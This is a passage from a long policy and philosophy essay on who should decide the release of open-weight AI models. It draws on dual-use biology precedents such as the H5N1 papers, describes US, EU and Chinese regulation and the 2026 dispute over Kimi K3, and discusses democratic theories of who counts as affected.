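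Jonathan Glover, who wrote a well-known paper on such arguments in 1975, was not persuaded by the usual reply, "What if everyone did it?" *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that he could not see how to describe the action everyone is supposed to do. It might be publishing any model, publishing one that can attack hospitals, or publishing one when a rival is a month behind. The two developers don't face this difficulty, because they need only consider what they are both about to do for the same reason. Glover also pointed out that an act that seems to make no difference can start or stop a spiral. If one developer publicly promises to wait, the other may no longer be 95% sure that it will publish, and then has a reason to wait too. But the promise helps only if the other developer believes it, which is hard when the company making it could gain by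 publishing first.

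## Governments and independent authorities as decision-makers

Two rival developers may each doubt the other's promise to delay a release, but a law can make both of them wait. A government might decide on each release itself, leave the decision to an independent body, or set rules under which companies decide. Philosophers compared these arrangements for biology long before powerful AI models existed, because research that helps doctors fight a disease can also help someone spread one.

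### Five ways to control dangerous research

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, described five options, from complete freedom for the scientist to complete control by the state.

| Option | Who decides in biology | Equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the scientist | Researchers choose their experiments, and they and journal editors decide what to publish | Any developer publishes what it likes |
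| Institutional control | A university committee approves experiments, and the state regulates only physical safety. Researchers and editors still decide what to publish | A company's own safety board reviews its models, and the state only makes it guard its computers |
| Institutional and governmental control | The same people decide, but laboratories need licences, and staff need training and background checks | A company needs a licence to train a powerful model, but decides for itself whether to publish |
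| Independent authority | Scientists, security experts and ethicists have the final say on experiments and publication | A similar body must approve the release of any powerful model |
| Government control | The government has the final say on both | A ministry decides, model by model |

Miller and Selgelid reject leaving everything to the scientist. Most scientists mean well, but they aren't security experts, their careers depend on publishing, and they may not know the facts that matter. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The danger of publishing this depended largely on whether terrorists could get hold of smallpox and alter it the same way. Governments kept secret what they knew about old Soviet smallpox stocks, so neither the researchers nor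 the journal's editors could judge the danger.

Miller and Selgelid also reject government control, because they think governments tend to overvalue security and extend their own power. They reject purely institutional control because it lacks licences and background checks and has no advantage that makes up for this. They find no decisive reason to prefer either of the two remaining options, licensing and an independent authority, and want both worked out in more detail.

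The choice between licensing and an independent authority matters a great deal for open models. Under licensing, Moonshot would need permission to train a model like Kimi K3 but could then publish it as it liked, whereas an independent authority would have to approve its publication.

The case for an independent authority is stronger in AI than in biology. One drawback of such a body is that it takes decisions away from universities, where academic freedom matters and colleagues review one another's plans. That drawback doesn't apply to Moonshot, which is a company, and Miller and Selgelid point out that companies mainly pursue profit and usually have no ethics committee overseeing them.

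If scientists learn only at the end of a project whether they can publish, they may avoid important subjects, and this problem applies to AI too. A company that was refused permission to release its model openly could still sell it as a service, but the researchers who made BLOOM had nothing to sell and might have lost most of the value of their work if they had been refused. An authority could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria and giving developers a provisional opinion before they start training.

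### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the US government learned that two teams of scientists were about to publish papers on H5N1, a deadly strain of bird flu. With only a few changes to its proteins, the teams had made the virus able to spread between mammals, in this case ferrets. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, recall the fear that anyone with basic laboratory skills could use the papers to make a virus that could cause a pandemic.

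The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only give advice. Imperiale and Casadevall were members. The board first recommended publishing the papers without certain details and giving those details only to people who could show they needed them.

Nobody had the authority to decide who should receive the details. Berns (2014), in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, notes that one team worked in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no body was both able and willing to choose the recipients. Since 1985, American policy had recognised only two options for such research, open publication or classification as secret, and classifying work that scientists had done in ordinary laboratories was impractical. *Antipodal Biosecurity?* reports that the World Health Organization did not want a larger role either. The scientists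 revised their papers, the board changed its advice, and both papers were published in 2012 with the details included.

The US government then told the agencies that fund research to look for such dangers before the work begins. It also paused funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 until December 2017. The pause did not apply to other countries or to research funded by other sources.

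A journal faced a similar problem alone in 2013, when it received a paper on a new form of botulinum toxin that seemed to resist every available treatment. It published the paper but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, so other scientists could not check the finding or start work on an antidote. Later research showed that existing treatments worked against the toxin, and the danger was much smaller than the editors had feared. Their decision was reasonable given the evidence they had, but withholding the sequence made it harder to discover that the evidence was wrong.

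### What carries over to model weights

The board's first plan resembles the way Anthropic shares Claude Mythos with approved applicants. But anyone who received the missing flu details could have passed them on, just as anyone who downloads a model can. A need-to-know rule therefore requires someone with the authority to choose the recipients and a way to stop them from sharing what they get, and the board had neither. Anthropic can prevent sharing, but no public body gave it the authority to choose the recipients.

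Both kinds of control also come too late if they begin at publication. The board saw the flu papers only after the scientists had done the work. A regulator who first sees a model a week before its release date is in much the same position, because the company has already spent the money and promised its customers the weights. Berns adds that an author can submit a paper to one journal after another until an editor accepts it. A developer can likewise try several hosting sites, or put the weights on its own site.

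Outside experts can check a model with less disclosure, however. Scientists needed the toxin's sequence to test the journal's claim, but a government laboratory can learn a lot about a model's hacking skills by using it on the developer's servers. *The dual use of research ethics committees* points out that even in biology, scientists can often confirm a result without full disclosure of the dangerous details.

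Governments also influence biology and AI in different ways. They fund much of the research in biology and can attach conditions to the money, while private investors fund most leading AI models. But someone can do dangerous experiments with viruses in a fairly modest laboratory, whereas training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips. A state that controls the supply of those chips can influence who trains such models, even abroad.

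Any board that reviews models one by one would have trouble keeping up with releases. The flu board had months to review two papers, while Chinese companies recently released four strong open models in under five months.

### The case for the state

When each of the ten developers has a 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model and decides alone, the public gets the model 82.2% of the time. If one authority with equally good judgment decides for all ten, the figure drops to 15.9%, because only the authority's mistakes matter. A law can also make careful and careless companies wait equally long, so the careful ones don't lose customers by waiting.

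Voters can remove a government that allows a disastrous release or keeps a harmless model away from schools, but they cannot remove the directors of Z.ai. OpenAI accepts this argument, at least in public. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the company wrote that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The argument works only where people can vote freely, so it does not justify letting the Chinese government decide for its citizens.

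A state also knows things developers don't. Its intelligence agencies may have learned that a terrorist group is looking for help with a particular pathogen, which could make a model with modest skills in biology more dangerous than one would expect from its test scores. But outsiders can't check secret evidence, as the lawyers in the hydrogen bomb case discovered. Miller and Selgelid would put people with the highest feasible security clearance on their independent authority, so that someone other than government officials could examine the evidence.

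These arguments support public control, but they do not show that a minister should decide each case. A minister answers to voters, but she may also want to please a donor, look tough before an election or punish a company that criticised her. In many countries, elected politicians set the central bank's goals and the bank sets interest rates. An independent authority for AI could work similarly. It would have to follow the law, but ministers could not overturn its decision on a particular model.

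### Why people distrust the state with this decision

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its regulators. David Sacks, an investor who advises the Trump administration on AI from outside government, accuses Anthropic of attempting this. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also says that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

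The worry that safety tests would burden smaller companies more is reasonable, since the tests cost much the same for every company. If they cost $5 million per model, they would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spent $1 billion on training, but 50% to the costs of one that spent $10 million. Exempting weaker models removes most of this problem, because a company that can afford to train a rival to K3 can also afford to test it.

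Lobbying can also make rules too weak. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 under which the government may test advanced models before their release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with shortening the testing period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

Abuse of power is a more serious objection than capture. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Defense Department use Claude as it wished, the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the blacklisting, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. If the government had also had to approve new models before release, it could have punished Anthropic by not answering an application. A court can help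 only if the law sets enforceable criteria and deadlines. Vagle would build such protections into any licensing system, even if weights are not speech.

Delay matters more for open models if closed models don't have to wait. The American testing period is 30 days, but Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that the original proposal was 90 days. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models. If a government delayed only open models by 90 days, people who rely on them would be about six months behind. If it delayed closed models equally, the gap would stay at 93 days, but everybody would get new models later.

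No government can bind developers everywhere. Suppose five of the ten developers are American and the other five are in countries without restrictions. If the United States stops all five American developers, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful model falls only from 82.2% to 57.8%. The American public would lose the benefits of American companies' open models but still face most of the risk.

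### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments as part of a detailed review of open-weight models. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones. That has not happened so far, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had a slightly shorter lag behind closed models than Meta's best open model of 2024. *Geopolitical Considerations*, one part of the NTIA's review, weighed the benefits and risks of open models for US foreign policy. They could bring the US closer to allies and developing countries, but rival states could use American models to strengthen their armies. In July the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and advised the government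 to keep monitoring the risks.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of some closed weights but exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source development outside the rule. A company would have needed a licence to send certain weights to one foreign customer, but could have published the same weights without one. The exemption had a practical basis, since a developer cannot check the nationality of everyone who downloads a public file. Requiring an export licence for open weights would therefore amount to banning their publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

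Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, mainly writing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. K3 is therefore over the limit if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, as it probably did.

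The developer of a model over the limit must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether it is open or closed. The developer does not need permission to publish the model. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. Such an order would work much better against a hosted model than a published one.

In July 2026 China's President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and also "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He points out that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials evidently did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk.

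Webster doubts some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will close models once they start helping dissidents. Chinese platforms verify their users' identities and monitor what they post, so a dissident who wrote a leaflet with a private model would still struggle to distribute it unnoticed. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a change of policy. Beijing later announced draft export controls that may signal such a change, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

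### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models. According to PPC Land, officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have blocked unlicensed American access to them. Another plan would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared for innovation stopped each plan, but Kimi's success had since strengthened the case for restriction inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

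Microsoft published the industry letter four days later. Its signatories argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying the highest prices for every task, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thought a ban was the wrong remedy. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable tools, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect them all. They also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the original signatories but joined within a day.

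Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He said such a ban would mainly protect firms like his own from competition.

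Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights have little to do with that, since the government could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army. He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
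- It should act against large-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests for hacking, biology and loss of human control.

These tests could still lead to bans on particular models. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks. For an open model, that means nobody may publish it. Such a ban depends on what the model can do, while the restrictions under discussion in July depended on its maker's nationality. Amodei's approach is easier to justify to a hospital that wants to use K3, because the government would have to show that K3 itself was dangerous.

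The two sides also disagreed less than the quarrel suggested. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had called for mandatory government testing the month before. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules that require developers to reduce risks.

Anthropic would gain commercially from all three of Amodei's measures, because they would slow its Chinese competitors or raise their costs. That is a good reason to let someone else set the pass mark for the tests, though it doesn't make the measures wrong. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten China too. Without China's participation, American tests would not have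 kept GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro off the internet.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the US government had debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models and declined it. In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering two narrower proposals. One bill would forbid federal agencies to use or buy Chinese models, or software built on them. Part of the Senate's defence bill would make the Defense Department stop using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and models substantially derived from them. Neither proposal was law at that point, and neither would stop a private clinic from running K3.

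| Place | Main rules | Permission needed to publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary government testing for up to 30 days, and export controls on chips | No |
| European Union | Duties to test powerful models and reduce their risks, with fewer duties for weaker open models | No |
| China | Rules on public AI services, with draft export controls announced | No general requirement, but the government can stop a release |

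The American order of June 2026 expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licence for publishing models. A developer that refuses testing faces no penalty, although Fenwick suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) explains that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

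Ten days after Trump signed this order, however, the Commerce Department used another way to control access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the directive behind the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, which applied even to foreigners living in the United States. The government had no general power to license releases, but it could make a company shut down a model for everyone at very short notice. That is close to the worst combination, because developers had no regular procedure to follow and no assurance that the government would leave them alone.

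### What controls can reach after release

The directive worked because people could use the models only through Anthropic's own service. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same order would have closed its service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. A government therefore has the most control over a model before the weights are released, while one company in its territory still holds them.

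After release, a government can still act against large, visible organisations. It can tell cloud companies to stop hosting the model, make websites remove the file, forbid its own agencies to buy products that use it, and hold businesses liable for damage. Since most people use K3 through a host, these measures would affect many of them. But they would generally affect the least dangerous users most. The clinic would obey at once, a hobbyist might keep his copy, and a criminal gang would keep using the model. People can also evade rules against derived models by retraining a model, renaming it and not saying where it came from.

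Export controls on the weights themselves would amount to a ban on publishing them, and according to an article on the website Just Security, they do little to prevent domestic misuse. The controls could also backfire. According to another Just Security article, if the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, foreign universities and start-ups would build on Chinese models instead. The United States would then have even less influence over the safeguards in the models that most of the world uses.

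Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Chinese companies could avoid existing limits on buying advanced chips by renting time on them abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to export the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

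Such rules can slow the training of the next Kimi model, but they can do little about the current one, K3. A criminal who wants to run K3 needs about 64 accelerators for a few days and can rent them under a false name or through a company that looks respectable. An agency that watches for training runs, which use thousands of chips, would probably miss such a small rental.

A shortage of chips already makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese companies, so the November chip rule may both delay the next Chinese model and give its developer another reason to publish the weights.

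## The affected public as decision-maker, at home and abroad

Malaysians could not vote for the American government that decided in November who may send them advanced chips, or for the Chinese government that let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, though both decisions affect them. Many people believe that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. The intuition behind it, according to the political theorist Warren (2017) in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, is that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control.

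### Who counts as affected

The philosopher Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded that the list of voters must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. If only those affected by the actual decision had a say, nobody could draw up the list until after the vote. For example, publishing a model might change the life of a dissident who would use it. If the developer kept the model closed, her life would go on as before, and she would have had no claim to a say.

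The list of people affected is very long. The developer could have spent the same money on a medical model for Kenya or a tutoring model for Brazil, so people there have an interest in the choice too. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes Goodin's conclusion that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere".

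In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) concedes that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers. But he thinks it would be worse to take existing electorates as given, because then nobody could have demanded votes for women or Aboriginal Australians in the name of democracy.

Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle so they could draw boundaries, which Goodin's version doesn't let them do. If the whole world cannot vote on K3, it does not follow that China should vote instead.

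Lagerspetz also objects to giving votes to people with nothing at stake. Goodin thinks this does no harm because people with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and cancel one another out, but random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If a thousand speakers of an endangered language all voted for a developer to publish a model for it, and a million outsiders voted at random, the gap between the outsiders' votes for and against would typically be close to a thousand. The outsiders would therefore defeat the speakers about 16% of the time. Real outsiders also have prejudices. If each were just 50.1% likely to vote against the speakers, the speakers would lose about 84% of the time.

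Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a claim to take part in it either. In an example from the ANU School of Philosophy's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer affects Sherlock, but he has no right to any power over it. An investor in Anthropic who loses money when Moonshot publishes a good model is in much the same position. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five reasons why being affected might give someone a right to take part, including self-government and fairness, and rejects them all.

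Lagerspetz thinks a much weaker version may still be defensible. One plausible version is that if a decision could do people serious harm that they cannot avoid, someone who answers to them should take part in it. The hospitals that criminals might attack with GLM-5.3 meet this condition. So does the dissident if a government wants to ban the only model she can safely use, but the investor does not.

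### Why open release is a hard case

For most of history, a country's borders were a rough guide to whom its decisions affected. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* explains that neighbours used to deal with one another more often than with strangers, about more things, more deeply and with more certainty. Before American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese decisions affected almost no one outside Japan. Goodin thinks distance is no longer a good guide, and published model weights are an especially strong example, because people in nearly every country can download them on the day of release.

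Even a limited release can spread this way. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama model and offered the weights only to researchers and officials who applied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the weights leaked on 3 March. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it published the next version openly.

Voters can usually repeal a bad law, and people whom lawmakers ignored can campaign for its repeal, but nobody can undo the release of an open model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it before its effects become permanent. A Kenyan hospital would therefore need a say before a Chinese company releases a model, but Kenyans have no vote in China.

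A narrower principle gives a say only to those who must obey the resulting rules. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she said that women, who could be sent to the scaffold, should also be able to enter the legislature. This principle supports giving Chinese citizens a say in Chinese law, but it gives none to the Kenyan hospital, which is affected by Beijing's and Moonshot's decisions without having to obey either of them.

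*Defining the demos* proposes letting each people govern itself but forbidding it to harm outsiders. This requires no world electorate, and it fits how people already think about a factory that pollutes a river flowing into another country. But every capable open model creates some risk abroad, so somebody would still have to decide how much risk is too much. The rule also wouldn't help a Kenyan school that uses Chinese open models if Beijing stopped the release of the next one.

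### Telling people, asking them and letting them decide

A developer can be transparent by publishing its reasons and can consult the public by inviting comments, but neither gives it legitimacy, the right to decide for others. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and gave the public six weeks to comment, but Microsoft AI would decide what to do with the comments.

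Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing whether challenges have any force by counting how many decisions change after one. A company that receives 10,000 comments and changes nothing may have good reasons, but its critics had no power. They add that independent evaluators can inspect a leading laboratory's work and issue warnings, but cannot stop a release.

Transparency still matters, because a public body cannot sensibly authorise a release if the developer has hidden the test results. But a hospital manager who reads an excellent safety report and disagrees with it faces the same risk from the model as one who never saw it.

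Abiri thinks the underlying problem is a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern AI. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws a lesson from social media, where platforms let far more people publish but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

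In that article Abiri uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, for people's belief that power is rightful. That belief can be mistaken. Users may accept a popular company's decisions without having given it any authority, and the public may lose trust in a court that is fair. His remedies would help make power rightful and help people believe that it is. He wants institutions that people already recognise to make the rules, in terms they can understand, with an impartial body to hear challenges.

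Developers of open models can fairly argue that open release lets each community decide how its own copy behaves. If Kenyans dislike the values in K3, they can retrain it, whereas if they dislike the values in Claude, they can only complain to Anthropic. But communities still have no say in whether criminals get a copy, and a hospital can't retrain the one its attackers are using.

Another reply is that AI needs no new political community, because existing ones can already act through their legislatures. Parliaments authorise rules for aircraft and medicines, and elected members of the European Parliament voted on the AI Act. Legislatures can also make treaties. This reply seems right for rules about how people use models within a country, which a national parliament can make and enforce. It is much less convincing for release, because Kenya's parliament cannot stop a Chinese company from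 publishing a model, and the government that could stop it does not answer to Kenyans (or, through free elections, to the Chinese). The deficit is therefore real, but it is narrower than Abiri suggests because national parliaments can still govern use.

### What people have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, to contribute principles for an AI model. Researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, then compared them. According to Abiri, the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, and the public put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

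The experiment's result was not binding. Abiri notes that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never mentions the experiment, and he thinks the company ignored evidence that public input works. The experiment does show that ordinary people can write principles a developer can use. But the participants were all Americans, and they were asked how a model should behave, which the developer can change in the next version, not whether to publish its weights.

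A citizens' assembly requires more of its members. Organisers choose them by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear and question experts and campaigners, discuss the matter over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens did this on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Their recommendations bound nobody either, but parliament then called a referendum, and voters changed the constitution in May 2018. An assembly on open models would need a similar link to a body that can make law.

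Another proposal gives the public a role within the company, through an elected board or one that mixes staff, experts and citizens. The best-known similar body is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy. Abiri thinks such a board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having the power to make them.

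Elections would give the affected public a better say if more people voted in them. In 2012 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if at least 30% of them voted. Fewer than 700,000 of its roughly one billion users did. Most voted against the changes, and the company made them anyway. Users are also the wrong electorate for a release decision, because a release can harm people who have never used the model, such as a patient in a hospital attacked with its help.

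Surveys are cheaper, but their wording can strongly affect the results. In a 2025 poll by the website YouCongress, AI experts were split on whether to prohibit future open-source models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The split is surprising because the question strongly invites a yes. It is worded as if the model is dangerous, which is usually the point in dispute, and leaves out anything that people would lose. A question about banning a model that rural hospitals use to find their own security flaws might get a very different answer, even if the model were the same. The poll also asked experts, so it doesn't show what the public thinks.

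### Adding up preferences

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole process of making an AI system. They list the points at which developers could take collective input, starting with whether to build and deploy the system at all. Later points include the choice of training data, labels and training goals. The paper is a framework and includes no trial.

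The theory gives a warning about votes on release. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Publish now | Wait six months | Keep closed |
| Hospitals | Wait six months | Keep closed | Publish now |
| Software companies | Keep closed | Publish now | Wait six months |

The software companies would rather keep the model closed, but if it is going to be published, they want that to happen now, while their engineers are ready. Two of the three groups prefer publishing now to waiting, two prefer waiting to keeping the model closed, and two prefer keeping it closed to publishing now. Whichever option the groups choose, a majority would prefer a different one. If they vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting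 decides the outcome.

This cannot happen if the possible answers lie on a single scale and everybody prefers answers closer to their own. Suppose five people say the highest yearly chance of a catastrophic attack they would accept is 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The middle answer, 0.5%, beats every other limit, because the three most cautious people prefer it to anything higher and the three least cautious prefer it to anything lower. A vote on a general limit is therefore less open to manipulation than a vote on what to do with K3.

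Someone must also decide how much each vote counts. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes the view that a person's influence should be proportional to their stake. That would help the thousand speakers of the endangered language, but every group has a reason to exaggerate its stake. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and they want people to set the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Somebody then has to choose the council, and the process has to start from an institution people already accept.

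### Countries that depend on other countries' models

A state with no leading AI company still needs a source of models. The day after the US government's June 2026 order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business in any country could download and run. The city government of Rio de Janeiro followed the next day with an open model that it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare interprets all three announcements as responses to American policy.

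Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with an earlier choice by Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in credit to build a national telephone network, without the demands for economic reform that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had become so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

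Downloaded weights, unlike a telephone network, need nothing more from their supplier, so Sharma argues that adopters' dependence comes from needing the next release. The rest of the system can also create dependence. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI service that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Developers in Southeast Asia protect themselves by building some regional models on American weights and others on Chinese ones.

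That works only while both countries keep publishing. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Days later Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models abroad and to train thousands of AI specialists in developing countries. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, Tan (2026) wrote from Singapore that China had spent four decades learning from the world and now had to decide how much of its own knowledge to share. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive at home.

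On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers foreign deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through an API, which leaves the model on its developer's servers. If the final rules prevent companies from publishing the weights of these models, a Kenyan school could still send questions to a Chinese company's next model but could not download it and run it independently of the company. CNAS therefore treats the draft as a matter of "AI sovereignty".

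According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the proposal is a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of open models, not that it has decided to. For Pettit, being able to do so at will is enough for domination, even if Beijing never does. The article adds that a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

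Countries that benefit from open models may also suffer the attacks those models make easier. A gang could use K3 to break into a Nairobi hospital that runs K3 to check its own software. Kenya therefore has strong interests on both sides, and a company in Beijing or a ministry in Washington can only guess how Kenyans would weigh them.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that the laws of countries like India and Brazil matter to everyone's safety, because people there can fine-tune powerful models that companies publish. It adds that poorer countries have shaped international rules before, for example by insisting that public health matters more than intellectual property rights.

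This is a good reason to give these countries a seat when others decide, but not to give each of them a veto. If five vetoes would block most good releases, nearly 200 would block almost all of them.

### Deciding together across borders

The main powers have so far offered other countries access and cooperation, but not a share in the decision. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. Under the G7's idea, the countries that have the models would choose whom to trust. China has since based the organisation in Shanghai, and its draft export controls would let Beijing decide what leaves the country.

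A body that made real decisions would need a voting rule. Some campaigners want a second chamber of the United Nations, directly elected by the world's people. Malta would have about 0.007% of the votes there, compared with 0.5% in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. Neither rule bases a country's votes on how much a release could harm it. A country with very few people might still have a great deal at stake if many of its hospitals were poorly protected.

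Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that Britain's Reform Acts, which extended the vote, came very late in the country's progress towards democracy. Likewise, international decision-making need not start with a world election. A government considering whether to allow a release could first hear from the countries the release would affect, publish its answer to their objections and let their experts see the tests. Kenya, for example, would still have no vote, but it would have more say than it does now.

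### Delay, majorities and public ignorance

Ireland took about a year and a half to go from the assembly's first meetings to the referendum. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that closed models were four to seven months ahead of open ones in hacking. An assembly that began work when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill would therefore finish long after an open model had caught up, so the public has to set limits on models before anyone builds them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which fix in advance how far prices must move before trading stops, so nobody has to decide during a panic.

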